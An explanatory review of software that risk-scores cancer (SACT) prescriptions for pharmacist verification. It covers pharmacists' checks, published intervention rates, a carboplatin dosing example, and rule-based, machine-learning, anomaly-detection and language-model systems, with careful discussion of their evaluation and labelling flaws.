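# Risk scoring of cancer prescriptions for pharmacist verification: automating routine checks while keeping oversight

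## What a pharmacist checks in a cancer prescription

Risk scoring is a way to decide which cancer prescriptions a hospital pharmacist should examine first or most closely. Software gives each prescription a risk score based on how likely it is to need a pharmacist's intervention. Some versions also weight the score by how much harm a mistake could do. The hospital picks a cut-off, and prescriptions above it get a full check. Those below it, the low-risk group, get a later check, a lighter one or none. This is appealing because in many hospitals a pharmacist examines every cancer prescription before the drug reaches the patient and usually changes nothing.

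Systemic anticancer therapy (SACT) is any drug treatment of cancer given by infusion, injection or mouth, including immunotherapy and targeted drugs as well as classical chemotherapy. In clinical verification, the pharmacist checks that a SACT prescription is right for the individual patient. The pharmacist uses a treatment protocol, the approved plan for a regimen, which sets out the drugs, doses, intervals, required tests and rules for changing doses. The pharmacist looks for drug-related problems, meaning anything about the patient's medicines that causes or could cause harm, whether or not someone made an error. A pharmacist intervention is the recorded query or proposed change that follows.

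### From prescriber to nurse

The Scottish Government's *[Revised] Guidance for the Safe Delivery of Systemic Anti Cancer Therapy* (2025) describes how cancer treatment is prescribed and checked. A consultant oncologist or haematologist decides to start treatment, normally after a meeting of the specialists involved, and the patient consents in writing. Treatment runs in cycles. Before each cycle, a trained member of staff reviews the patient's side effects, general fitness, blood results and any other tests the protocol names, and a qualified prescriber orders the cycle, nearly always electronically. The order goes to the pharmacy for clinical verification by a trained pharmacist or, in Scotland, a pharmacy technician.

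After that, an aseptic unit, a clean facility under pharmacy control, makes up the infusions and injections. Tablets go through ordinary dispensing. Ireland's national system blocks staff from preparing or dispensing a main drug until a prescriber and then a pharmacist have each marked it as verified, according to the National Cancer Control Programme's *NCIS Guide Pharmacist Verification* (2025). Finally, in the clinic or on the ward, two people check the drug, dose, route and patient against the prescription, and one of them gives the treatment.

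Most checks after the pharmacist's verification compare the product with the prescription, so they won't catch a wrong dose in the prescription itself. The pharmacy will prepare and label that dose as written, and it will match the prescription at the bedside. The nurse also checks the patient's condition before giving the drug, and sometimes catches the error then.

### What the check covers

Mainly at the first cycle, the pharmacist checks that the treatment is the one the specialists agreed on, that it suits the diagnosis and the patient's history, that the hospital has approved the protocol, and that the patient has consented. The pharmacist makes the other checks at every cycle. Streicher, Ranchon and colleagues (2026) collected 47 real cases from French hospital pharmacists in *Development and validation of ONCOPHARM-IP, a standardised tool for reporting pharmacists' interventions*.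 The cases include examples of most of the checks.

| Check | What the pharmacist asks | A case from Streicher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Are identity, age, height and weight correct and recent? | Weight not updated after a 10 kg loss |
| Diagnosis | Does the drug suit this cancer? | Cetuximab for a patient with a RAS mutation |
| Protocol | Is this the regimen that the team chose? | A regimen with rituximab in place of the same one without it |
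| Cycle and interval | Is this the right cycle, and has enough time passed? | Two durvalumab infusions too close together |
| Dose | Are the sums and units right, and have earlier reductions carried over? | Bevacizumab at 85 mg/kg instead of 5 mg/kg |
| Blood results | Are the counts within the protocol's limits? | Chemotherapy for a patient short of neutrophils, the white cells that fight infection |
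| Organ function | Can the kidneys and liver cope with this dose? | Cisplatin despite high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function |
| Interactions | Do other medicines, food or allergies conflict? | Bosentan, which may weaken the effect of paclitaxel |
| Supportive drugs | Are the drugs against sickness and reactions there? | Antiemetic left out |

The last check is cumulative dose. Some drugs have a maximum total dose over the patient's whole treatment, so the pharmacist has to add up the doses given in earlier cycles.

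Pharmacists get much more help with some of these checks than with others. The Irish system calculates doses and displays cumulative totals, but it has no interaction checker, and whether it lists the patient's regular medicines depends on local hospital practice. A pharmacist there may have to find interactions unaided, and may not know about one if those medicines are not listed.

### Carboplatin with paclitaxel, cycle 3

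When a patient is due a third cycle of carboplatin with paclitaxel, a common pairing in gynaecological cancer, the pharmacist has already checked the diagnosis and the choice of regimen at cycle 1. The pharmacist now checks that the planned date leaves the full interval after cycle 2, that the blood counts have recovered, and that the prescription includes the drugs that guard against an allergic reaction to paclitaxel. Paclitaxel can also damage nerves, so tingling in the hands or feet since the last cycle may call for a lower dose. Symptoms reported in clinic are easily missed when the prescription is written. *Clinical, economic and organizational impact of pharmacist interventions on injectable antineoplastic prescriptions* (Zecchini, Vo and colleagues, 2020) lists 21 interventions at a hospital in Grenoble that expert panels thought had prevented a hospital stay or permanent disability.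 Four of them involved paclitaxel prescribed at full dose despite nerve symptoms that should have led to a reduction.

Then there is the carboplatin. Prescribers set the doses of many cancer drugs by body surface area, but the kidneys clear most carboplatin from the blood, so they use the Calvert formula:

dose in mg = target AUC × (kidney filtration rate in mL/min + 25)

AUC stands for "area under the curve" of the drug's concentration in the blood plotted against time. It measures the total exposure the prescriber is aiming for. The 25 accounts for drug that leaves the body by routes other than filtration by the kidneys.

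At cycle 1 the patient has a filtration rate of 75 mL/min and a target AUC of 5, so the dose is 5 × (75 + 25) = 500 mg. By cycle 3 the rate has fallen to 45 mL/min, so the dose should be 5 × (45 + 25) = 350 mg. If the prescriber repeats the old 500 mg, the patient receives 43% too much, giving an AUC of about 7.1 instead of 5.

The 500 mg is an ordinary dose of carboplatin, the arithmetic behind it was correct, and it matches the previous cycle. Only the new blood result shows that it is wrong. The Irish system alerts the pharmacist if the creatinine or weight used to calculate a dose has changed between the prescriber's verification and the pharmacist's. That helps if the new result arrives in that gap, but not if nobody has repeated the test. The system also warns when a dose differs by more than 5% from earlier cycles, but here it would flag the correct 350 mg and not the mistaken 500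 mg.

A recent creatinine result can also mislead. Clinicians estimate the filtration rate from measured creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A patient with wasted muscles produces little of it, so the estimate comes out too high. In one of the French cases, the formula gave a dose of 1,550 mg of carboplatin for such a patient, and nobody had applied the usual cap of 1,000 mg. At an AUC of 5, that dose implies a filtration rate of 285 mL/min, more than twice the rate of healthy kidneys.

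Carboplatin appears in nearly every set of intervention records. Ranchon, Salles and colleagues found in *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients* (2011) that it accounted for 35 of 167 dose errors (21%) at a teaching hospital in Lyon, though it made up less than 3% of the cancer drugs prescribed. In Grenoble, it was the drug most often involved in a problem. An out-of-date creatinine there often led to too low a dose, which does no visible harm on the day but may make the treatment less effective.

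### How often the check finds something

The published rates for cancer drugs run from under 2% to more than a quarter of prescriptions.

Ranchon and colleagues followed 6,607 prescriptions over a year from June 2006 and found at least one error in 341 of them (5.2%). They defined an error as a failure in the treatment process that harmed or could have harmed the patient. This included mistakes in preparing and giving the drugs, but 408 of the 449 errors were in prescribing. Reviewers judged that 81% of the intercepted errors would have had no effect on the patient and that between four and eight would have been fatal, including one in which the prescriber wrote 300 mg of vinorelbine instead of 30 mg.

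The Grenoble team counted drug-related problems, a broader category, in 1,989 prescriptions for injectable drugs over ten weeks. They found them in 200 prescriptions (10.1%), which led to 237 interventions. More than half concerned a dose that was too high or too low. Twenty-one interventions had a major impact, and the panels thought 95 made no clinical difference.

The highest rate from direct observation comes from an older and much smaller study, *Evaluation of clinical interventions made by pharmacists in chemotherapy preparation* (Knez, Laaksonen and Duggan, 2010). Two researchers watched pharmacists at a London cancer centre screen 85 prescriptions and make 19 interventions, a rate of 22%. The study counted anything that made the pharmacist step in, even missing administrative details. With so few prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 32%.

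At the low end, a one-year count of 14,854 electronic prescriptions in university teaching hospitals found about 15 prescribing errors per 1,000 orders. Assessors rated the potential clinical impact of about 10 of those 15 as significant or worse. Two other counts fall in between. Streicher and colleagues cite a three-year French study that found problems in 3% of nearly 30,000 prescriptions. *Patient safety and the value of pharmaceutical intervention in a cancer hospital* reports medication errors in 274 of 6,014 prescriptions (4.5%).

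Much of the variation in these figures comes from what each team chose to count, so they shouldn't be read as measures of how careful the prescribers were. Almost half of the prescribing errors in Lyon were missing data, such as a signature, a weight or a date. Without those, 212 errors remain, about 3 for every 100 prescriptions. Knez and colleagues cite another study with an error rate of 17.1%, in which about half of the errors were missing consent forms. In *Learning from Interventions Within Cancer Services*, Flynn, Poulsom and colleagues (2024) logged 124 interventions in twelve weeks at an English hospital. The largest group, 36%, were queries about funding, which a pharmacist has to resolve but which don't lead to wrong doses.

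How the hospital writes its prescriptions matters too. In Lyon the doctors wrote by hand on standard forms. Zecchini and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found the highest rate, 27.6%, in a centre without computerised prescriptions, and rates below 2% in recent studies of centres with them. Their own hospital had electronic prescribing and standard protocols but still reached 10.1%, which they attributed to the large share of prescriptions by junior doctors and to creatinine values that nobody had updated in the system. *Non-intercepted dose errors in prescribing antineoplastic treatment* (Mattsson, Holm and Michelsen, 2015) compared electronic with paper orders and found fewer calculation errors with electronic orders but new errors of other kinds, so the overall rate did not fall.

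An intervention also doesn't always mean that the prescriber made an error. Prescribers in Grenoble turned down about a quarter of the pharmacists' proposals. *The impact of patient information on prescribing errors*, which studied pharmacists' queries about cancer drugs and other drugs, found that cancer drugs drew many queries but only 14.9% of those led to a correction. Many of the queries concerned laboratory values slightly outside the limits. A hospital whose pharmacists ask about every borderline result will have a high intervention rate, even though its prescribing may be very safe.

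An intervention appears in the data only if someone records it. The London researchers watched pharmacists work and recorded what they saw, which should catch more than a busy pharmacist's own log. Flynn and colleagues noticed that fewer queries were recorded during extremely busy periods and thought it likely that some interventions had gone unrecorded. Developers use such logs to train scoring software, so the gaps carry over into the software.

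Nearly all of this evidence concerns injectable drugs. For tablets, *Details of oral anticancer drug prescription audits by community pharmacists* (Shibutani, Ikou and colleagues, 2026) examined 384 queries that community pharmacists had sent to a Japanese cancer hospital over nineteen months. The prescriber changed the prescription in 77% of cases. The most common problem was the length of treatment, which makes sense for drugs that patients take at home for a set number of days and then stop. The queries amount to 0.2% of 184,688 prescriptions, but that total includes all kinds of drugs, so the rate for cancer tablets alone must be higher, though it is unknown.

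### What pharmacists miss

These rates all leave out problems that nobody noticed. In Lyon, the pharmacists' own review was how prescribing errors were found, so an error they missed was counted only if someone caught it later. Even so, 13 errors of all kinds reached patients, including three in the prescription itself. None of the patients were harmed. The researchers also attributed four errors to the pharmacists' analysis, a category that covers both their own mistakes and their failures to spot someone else's.

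Pharmacists sometimes lack the information they need to check a prescription. Knez and colleagues found two interventions at the later stage, when a pharmacist releases the finished drug. Both were dose changes for poor kidney or liver function. The blood results had not come back when the pharmacist first screened the prescription, and the order had gone ahead to avoid a delay. In Grenoble, the panels judged nine interventions potentially harmful, and the prescribers rejected all nine. Five of these were potentially harmful because the patient's condition had changed and nobody had entered the change in the record.

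Pharmacists do not always check every recommended item. Ueki, Suzuki and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer-Chemotherapy-Related Regimen Checks Performed by Pharmacists of General Hospitals*, listed 19 recommended items and asked pharmacists at 14 Japanese hospitals to check prescriptions first as they normally did, then using the list. Their normal check covered 12.4 of the 19 items on average. With the list, they covered 18.6 and raised 41 queries in 375 checks (10.9%), compared with 27 in 345 (7.8%) before. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the two periods involved different patients. But the extra queries included some about hepatitis B, which certain cancer drugs can reactivate, and this is consistent with pharmacists finding more problems when they check more items.

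So a full pharmacist check is an imperfect standard against which to judge software.

### The workload

In the Japanese hospitals, the list gave pharmacists more to look for and lengthened the average check from 4 minutes 14 seconds to 6 minutes 18 seconds. At two hospitals that still kept paper records, it roughly doubled the time.

A few minutes per prescription adds up at a large hospital. The ten hospitals whose pharmacists tested the French reporting tool each make between 20,000 and 79,316 injectable cancer preparations a year. A preparation is a single bag or syringe, and in Grenoble each prescription led to about 2.7 of them. At that ratio, the busiest of the ten hospitals handles about 30,000 prescriptions a year. Checking them would take 2,100 hours at the Japanese times, or 3,100 with the full list, which is the work of between one and two full-time pharmacists. This estimate is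 crude because it combines data from two countries and probably leaves out much of the time pharmacists spend following up with prescribers.

If the rates from the larger studies hold, pharmacists spend 90% or more of that time on prescriptions that turn out to need no change. This supports prioritising, though somewhat less strongly than it seems to, because repeat cycles of a familiar regimen, which seem the safest to skip, are also the quickest to check. In the Japanese hospitals, a normal check took 2 minutes 22 seconds longer for a patient's first treatment than for a later one.

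The Scottish Government notes that cancer drugs make up the largest share of the new medicines its health service adopts each year, which is increasing pressure on SACT services. Its revised guidance, which hospitals were to implement from July 2026, keeps verification for every first cycle but allows fewer or less frequent checks from cycle 2 for regimens that have passed a national risk assessment. Because this approach sorts patients by regimen, it would put two women on carboplatin and paclitaxel in the same group even if one had stable kidney function and the other's filtration rate had just dropped from 75 to 45. Scoring each prescription is intended to distinguish between such patients.

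## How software gives a prescription a risk score

A hospital that wants to rank its cancer prescriptions by risk must first define risk. A prescription may be risky because it is likely to contain an error, because an error in it would do great harm, or because the patient is likely to have severe side effects even at the right dose. A score designed to measure one of these risks can rank prescriptions quite wrongly on another.

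### Chance of error, harm and toxicity

For the carboplatin patient whose kidney function has fallen, a score for the chance of error should be high if the prescriber repeats the old 500 mg dose and low if the prescriber cuts it to 350 mg. A toxicity score could well be high in both cases, because it mostly describes the patient, who has poor kidney function and is taking a toxic drug either way.

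Researchers in London have built a model that predicts whether a patient's kidney or liver function will get worse during chemotherapy. The forecast can help a clinic decide whose blood to test more often. It could also feed into a score for prescription errors, since a dose based on kidney function goes out of date sooner when the kidneys are failing. But it can't replace that score, because it may give a high score to a correct prescription for a frail patient and a low score to a fit patient's prescription with a misplaced decimal point.

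Weighting each error by its harm can change the ranking again. Suppose one prescription has a 10% chance of lacking an antiemetic and another has a 1% chance of containing a tenfold overdose. The first prescription ranks higher on probability alone. If the hospital counts the overdose as 100 times as bad, the weighted scores are 0.1 and 1, and the order reverses. The figure of 100 is a judgement that someone has to make and defend.

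Most of the problems that pharmacists caught in Lyon and Grenoble would have done little or no harm, so developers who want a score to reflect potential harm have few serious errors to work with. Software trained to predict all pharmacist interventions will learn mostly from minor ones. The systems described below estimate the chance of a problem, or of a proxy for one, and leave the pharmacist to judge how much harm it could do.

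### Fixed rules

The oldest kind of checking software applies rules that pharmacists and doctors write by hand. A rule for carboplatin might flag any dose based on a creatinine result more than a week old. The software reads structured data such as age, weight, blood results and current drugs, tests each condition, and returns yes or no. It needs no training data, and the pharmacist can see why an alert appeared.

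Writing good rules involves some guesswork. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from a hospital in Seoul with 44 rules about patients' characteristics and 1,129 about drug interactions. It covers only anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent blood clots. The right dose of some of these depends on why the patient is taking them, so the software has to infer the reason. It classifies the reason as treatment if the record shows a recent clot, as prevention if an orthopaedic team prescribed the drug around the time of an operation, and otherwise as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The inferred reason matched the one in the notes for 252 of 284 prescriptions (88.7%).

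A pilot run also showed that some rules fetched out-of-date laboratory results and others miscalculated the length of treatment. Pharmacists judged 583 of 667 alerts (87.4%) technically correct. Rules for SACT could have the same faults. For example, a carboplatin rule that uses last month's creatinine will pass the 500 mg dose.

Critics usually complain that rules raise too many alarms. Jeong and colleagues cite a Korean study in which doctors overrode 73% of the alerts from a national checking system, and studies from other countries that found override rates between 62% and 95%. Rules also miss problems that their writers didn't anticipate. And if alerts are yes-or-no, twenty prescriptions that each break a rule look equally risky until someone gives the rules different weights.

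### Models trained on past interventions

Instead of writing rules, developers can take several years of prescriptions, label each by whether a pharmacist intervened, and train a model to predict that label. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that models working from structured hospital records mostly used decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a prescription, such as whether the patient is over 70 or the creatinine is above a limit. A common method, gradient boosting, builds many small trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. For a new prescription, the model outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of an intervention.

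Corny and colleagues published an early French example in 2020. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* (Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues, 2021) describes the inputs as patient details such as age, weight and sex, together with alerts from rules about dose, frequency and route. The label was 1 if a pharmacist had intervened and 0 if not, and the output was a score for each patient. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, the system flagged 74% of the orders that needed an intervention (its sensitivity), and 74% of the orders it flagged needed one (its precision). So it missed about a quarter of the problem orders, and about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. The work covered general prescribing and is now six years old.

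*A machine learning-based clinical predictive tool to identify patients at high risk* (Abdo, Gallay and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from Reims that ranks newly admitted patients, rather than prescriptions, to choose who should get medication reconciliation. In reconciliation, someone compares the drugs a patient took at home with those the hospital has prescribed. This takes about 50 minutes per patient, and the hospital did it for 4.3% of admissions in 2022. The model uses 52 inputs, including the ward, the time of admission, the number of drugs of each class and whether a junior doctor wrote the prescription. It is trained to predict unintended discrepancies between the two drug lists. These are real errors, but they have little to do with whether the third cycle of a cancer regimen has the right dose.

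The headline results from Reims are a sensitivity of 75% and a precision of 65%. Precision was 52% with the original mix of patients, and rose to 65% when the team removed patients without discrepancies from the test data until there were about as many patients without discrepancies as with them.

Abdo and colleagues then simulated real use on 317 patients, 93 of whom (29%) had a discrepancy. Of the 110 patients with the highest scores, 45% had one, compared with 21% of 110 patients picked at random. They call this an improvement of 113%. However, the random group had fewer discrepancies than expected, and compared with the overall rate of 29%, the improvement is about 50%. The 207 patients ranked lower still included more than 40 with discrepancies, roughly a fifth of that group.

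Precision depends heavily on how common the problem is, so these figures are hard to apply to cancer drugs. The results on the original mix imply that the Reims model flagged about 45% of the patients who had no discrepancy. If a cancer score performed equally well in a hospital where 3% of prescriptions contain a problem, it would flag about 460 of every 1,000 prescriptions, and only 22 or 23 of those would contain one.

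Missing data can also distort such models' scores. The Reims team replaced missing measurements with the average for all patients. In a cancer score, that would give a patient with no recent creatinine result an average value, hiding a gap that a pharmacist should ask about. Missing data seem to have had the opposite effect in the Seoul system, which also contains a trained model. One hospital with many missing laboratory results got a larger share of its alerts from the model. Jeong and colleagues point out that such alerts can be a nuisance but can also show that nobody is monitoring the patient properly.

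### Anomaly detection

Some methods need no record of past interventions. Most past prescriptions were acceptable, so these methods flag new ones that look different.

Nagata and colleagues tried this for doses at Kyushu University Hospital in Japan. They built a separate model for each of 21 drugs taken by mouth, using three inputs: the patient's age, the patient's weight and the daily dose. Each past prescription becomes a point in a three-dimensional space, and the method, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around nearly all of them. For a new prescription x it calculates

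f(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²) − ρ

Each xᵢ is a past prescription and αᵢ is its weight. The exponential term is close to 1 when the new prescription is similar to the past one and close to 0 when they are far apart, and γ controls how quickly it falls with distance. The sum measures how closely the new prescription resembles past ones. If the sum exceeds the threshold ρ, f(x) is positive and the prescription counts as normal, while a negative f(x) means it counts as abnormal. The team chose settings that allowed about 1% of past prescriptions to count as abnormal.

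The models flagged 27 of 31 real dosing errors (87%) that pharmacists had caught in 2019. Many of the errors were large, and half the overdoses were at least 1.88 times the maximum dose. One of the four errors the models missed was celecoxib at 1.33 times the maximum. The researchers also created artificial errors by changing doses to twice the maximum or a tenth of the minimum. On average, the models caught 96% of these overdoses and 79% of these underdoses, but they caught only 18% of the underdoses for one antibiotic.

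In that test the precision was about 98%, but half of the test prescriptions were errors. In the hospital's records, errors made up between 0.01% and 0.44% of the prescriptions for each drug. If the true rate is 0.1%, 100,000 prescriptions contain 100 errors, of which the models might catch 87. They would also flag about 1,000 correct prescriptions, because about 1% of normal ones fall outside the boundary, so only about one alert in twelve would identify an error.

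None of the 21 drugs treats cancer, though one, aprepitant, prevents sickness from chemotherapy. The method also uses only age, weight and dose, so for a drug like carboplatin it would treat 500 mg as normal whatever the patient's kidney function. A useful version would need the current filtration rate, and probably the target AUC and cycle number. But each added input leaves fewer comparable past prescriptions, which makes it harder to tell what is unusual.

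Researchers at Sainte-Justine, a mother-and-child hospital in Montreal, looked at which drugs patients take together and ignored doses. In *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions*, Hogue, Chen and colleagues (2020) adapted a neural network called GANomaly and developed it on more than a million drug lists from the hospital's records. The network compresses a list into a short code and then tries to rebuild it from the code. It rebuilds common combinations well but unusual ones badly, so a drug it fails to rebuild counts as atypical. During training, a second network compares real lists with rebuilt ones, which makes the rebuilt lists more realistic.

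Twenty-five pharmacists rated 12,471 orders as typical or atypical before seeing the network's output. They rated 631 as atypical. The network flagged 470 orders, including 166 of those 631, which gave it a sensitivity of 26% and a precision of 35%. It was better at identifying whole lists of orders that contained something unusual, with a sensitivity of 75% and a precision of 49%. These list-level figures rose to 87% and 66% when the pharmacists then saw the output for each list and said whether they agreed with it. The network's output was the same both times, so the whole gain came from pharmacists changing their minds after seeing it.

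Hogue and colleagues say their network shouldn't be used alone, because some atypical orders are legitimate and some common habits are poor practice. For example, if a hospital's doctors routinely fail to update creatinine values, carboplatin doses based on old results will look typical.

Anomaly detection systems can look very good when they are judged only by their alerts, because this leaves out the problems they miss. Hêche and colleagues found that studies of these systems often reported a precision above 75% but did not systematically measure sensitivity, the share of problem prescriptions that a system catches. In a trial that Nagata and colleagues describe, a commercial machine-learning system called MedAware raised 282 alerts on 78,017 prescriptions, and 135 of those alerts led to a change or a cancellation. Almost half of the alerts were useful, which is excellent by the standards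 of fixed rules. But if at least 1% of the prescriptions had a problem, the system caught fewer than one in five of the problem prescriptions.

### Rules and a model together

The Seoul system combines its rules with a gradient-boosting model that predicts whether a pharmacist will intervene. The score is 1 if any rule flags the prescription; otherwise, it is the model's predicted probability of an intervention. The rules catch known mistakes, such as a dose that is too high for the patient's kidney function, and the model can detect unusual patterns that no rule describes.

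Jeong and colleagues trained the model on 75,200 anticoagulant prescriptions from 2020, of which 812 (1.1%) were labeled as errors. They then tested the whole system at that hospital and two others. At least two pharmacists read each of the 1,880 anticoagulant prescriptions from the test days and found 120 that needed an intervention. The system flagged 522 prescriptions (28%), including all 120 of these.

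No other system described here did as well, but the evidence is limited. The test lasted two days at the hospital where the team developed the system, five days at a second, and five days plus one later day at a third. The system caught all 12 problem prescriptions at the first hospital, but with so few, its true sensitivity could be as low as 73.5%. Jeong and colleagues warn against reading too much into the absence of misses, partly because the system raises an alert whenever either component does, which makes alerts more likely.

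Another defect of the score is that every rule violation gets a 1, so a minor interaction ranks the same as a large overdose and above a prescription that the model rates at 95%. Interactions accounted for between 29% and 48% of the alerts, and few of those led to an intervention. A pharmacist working from the top of the list would review many of them before reaching prescriptions that only the model had flagged. Because SACT has many possible interactions, a hospital would probably want to grade the rules by severity before combining them with a model.

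### Language models with a knowledge base

Rules and decision trees need information in structured fields, but much of what matters for a prescription is in free text, such as a clinic letter that mentions tingling fingers or a note that the patient has lost weight. Large language models can read this text, but they sometimes invent facts, which is dangerous if the invented fact is a maximum dose.

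In *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, a preprint from Shanghai, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by making the language model look facts up. They first used language models to extract doses, warnings and interactions from drug documents into a database, with the source text attached to each entry. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, all released in 2024 or 2025, for this extraction.

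One of their examples concerns a cancer drug. A 59-year-old woman takes abemaciclib for breast cancer and rifampicin for tuberculosis. Rifampicin makes the body break down many drugs faster, including abemaciclib, so the cancer treatment may not work. The system handles a prescription like hers in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the check into small tasks, such as the dose of abemaciclib and its interactions with her other drugs.
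2. Ordinary software, following fixed rules, turns each task into a database query. This step involves no language model, so it cannot introduce invented facts.
3. For doses, the software picks the most specific rule that fits the patient. If there is none for someone of her age and kidney function, it falls back on a more general one.
4. A language model compares the prescription with the evidence and writes a report that links each finding to its source.

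The report also lists missing information. If a drug needs a lower dose in kidney disease and the record contains no kidney results, the system should flag the missing results instead of passing the prescription. That would be valuable for carboplatin. But the output is a list of findings and gaps, so a hospital that wanted a risk score would have to work out how to turn it into a number.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on the records of 100 hospital inpatients. For each patient they looked at five kinds of problem, including doses and interactions, which gave 500 points to check. Their account of this test does not name the language model that they used. They compared the system with a senior pharmacist working from memory and with the hospital's rule-based software, which staff had maintained for over 20 years. The reference standard contained 37 problems. The percentages in the preprint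 correspond to these counts:

| Who or what checked | Points flagged | Real problems found | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist from memory | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| Hospital's fixed rules | 48 | 25 | 12 |
| Language-model system | 35 | 26 | 11 |

The new language-model system found only one more problem than the old rules did. Its main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms, 9 compared with 23. It also found most of the problems that depended on a patient's special circumstances, such as poor kidney function or frailty, while the rules found none of them. It did worst at checking whether a drug suited the diagnosis, where more than half of its alerts were wrong. For instance, it flagged salt solution because the product information doesn't list flushing a drip line as a use.

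The way the team decided what counted as a problem favours the new system. The 37 problems are those the same senior pharmacist found when reviewing the records a second time, with the help of information retrieved from the system's own database. If the database lacks a warning, neither the system nor the pharmacist is likely to detect the problem, and an undetected problem isn't counted as a miss. If the old rules correctly flag something that the database doesn't cover, the alert may be counted as false.

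The gaps could be substantial. In a separate test, the extraction step missed about one in seven of the facts that an expert found in 100 drug documents. If an independent team checked the same patients and found ten more problems that the database didn't cover and the system missed, the system's sensitivity would drop from 70% (26 of 37) to 55% (26 of 47).

The comparison still shows how well the system uses the evidence it retrieves, because the pharmacist and the language model had access to the same information and the model missed 11 problems that the pharmacist found with it. It can't show how many problems the system would miss in practice, and it isn't a fair test of the system against the old rules. It also doesn't prove the preprint's claim that retrieval more than doubled the pharmacist's own detection rate, since anyone reading a record for the second time may notice more.

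A second experiment has a similar weakness. The team had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write more than 1,000 faulty prescriptions by breaking the instructions in drug leaflets. The system caught 95% of the errors, compared with 52% without the database and the step-by-step method. This is good evidence that looking things up helps, but errors that directly contradict a leaflet are the easiest kind for a system built on such documents to find.

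### What the labels get wrong

Even developers who don't use language models need a record of which prescriptions were wrong, at least to test their software. Most use pharmacists' interventions, but an intervention doesn't reliably indicate an error.

*The impact of patient information on prescribing errors*, the Japanese study of pharmacists' queries, found that 15.9% of queries about cancer drugs (191 of 1,200) led to a correction, compared with 69% for stomach and bowel drugs. (The paper's discussion section gives the cancer drug figure as 14.9%.) A model trained to predict interventions at that hospital would give high scores to cancer prescriptions with slightly abnormal blood results, even though most of these went ahead unchanged.

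The low figure may not be typical. The study counted only interventions based on patient information in the hospital's system, such as laboratory results, weight and allergies, and left out others, such as queries about duplicate drugs and length of treatment. Earlier studies of chemotherapy found that 30% to 40% or more of the prescriptions that pharmacists queried were corrected. A query that changes nothing can still be useful. For example, if the white cell count is just below the limit, the pharmacist may be right to ask even if the doctor has good reason to go ahead.

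Developers could instead label only the prescriptions that someone changed. This excludes many harmless queries but introduces other labelling mistakes, because a doctor may change a prescription when the patient's condition or wishes change, or may reject a pharmacist's good advice. King, Abraham and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning*, tried to predict the errors that clinicians catch in their own orders. Cancelled orders are easy to find in hospital records, but in one study that Hêche and colleagues reviewed, only about 70% of them were true errors.

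The label also depends on who does the checking. In *A retrospective study comparing interventions by oncology and non‐oncology pharmacists*, oncology pharmacists intervened in 18.5% of their outpatient chemotherapy consultations, while other pharmacists intervened in 11.3%. The two groups may have seen somewhat different patients, but the gap appeared both in patients receiving a drug for the first time and in the rest. If a hospital trained a model on both groups' records, the score would partly reflect who had been on duty. About half of the oncology pharmacists' interventions concerned side effects, which a pharmacist often learns about by talking to the patient. Software that reads only the prescription and blood results cannot predict those interventions.

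That study also suggests that repeat treatments are not necessarily safer than first ones. The specialists intervened for 14.5% of patients receiving a drug for the first time and 20.8% of the others, perhaps because side effects build up during treatment.

The most serious flaw is that any problem the pharmacist overlooked goes into the training data as a safe prescription. The Seoul study gives a rough idea of how many problems are missed. In routine records from 2020, 1.1% of the anticoagulant prescriptions were labelled as errors. When pharmacists reviewed every such prescription at the same hospital on two days in 2024, they found problems in 2.6%. The second figure is based on only 12 prescriptions with problems, and practice may have changed in four years. If the difference is real, though, more than half of the problems in the training data were labelled as safe.

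Training on such data lowers the score for the kinds of prescription in which pharmacists tend to overlook problems. Testing on this kind of data hides the error, because a real problem that no pharmacist recorded counts as a false alarm if the model flags it and as a success if the model misses it. To find the problems that both missed, someone has to check prescriptions with low scores carefully, for example in a randomised test.

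Careful recording can fix some of this. Streicher and colleagues designed a French reporting tool, ONCOPHARM-IP, to help pharmacists at different hospitals describe interventions on cancer drugs in the same way. A pharmacist records whether the problem lies with the patient, the protocol or the drug, chooses one of 24 types of problem and one of eight actions, and notes whether the doctor accepted the proposal. A model could then learn to predict accepted dose changes, for example, rather than queries about missing dates.

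Streicher and colleagues tested the tool by asking ten pharmacists who had not helped to design it to code 47 cases. The pharmacists chose the same broad category as the designers 90% of the time, the same type of problem 83% of the time and the same action 79% of the time. Everyone agreed on all three in only seven cases. When a prescription had the wrong date, for example, all of the pharmacists named the problem correctly but only 11% chose the same action as the designers. A model that predicts the type of problem or the right response will therefore have noisier labels than one that predicts only whether there is a problem. Since the pharmacists received cases already known to be problems, the test doesn't show how often they would agree on whether a case needs an intervention, which is the label that most risk scores use.

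### How much of this concerns cancer drugs

Streicher and colleagues also say that some studies have used artificial intelligence to find or rank drug-related problems in hospitals, but that none of those they cite focused on cancer drugs. A few other studies come close to doing so.

At Sainte-Justine, 731 of the 12,471 orders came from the oncology department. The network's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, was 0.32 for these orders and 0.30 for all departments, and both scores are poor. The oncology orders could be for any drug given to a patient on the ward, and the data did not include doses. An earlier model the team tried classified 28% of the oncology drug lists as atypical, compared with 8% in obstetrics and gynaecology. Cancer patients take unusual drug combinations for good reasons, so anomaly detection may well raise more false alarms for them.

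Zhu and colleagues used five groups of drugs, including cancer drugs, to design their database, but they report the hospital test results by type of problem, not by drug. The London model predicts organ failure in chemotherapy patients, not faulty prescriptions. None of these is a risk score developed and tested for SACT prescriptions.

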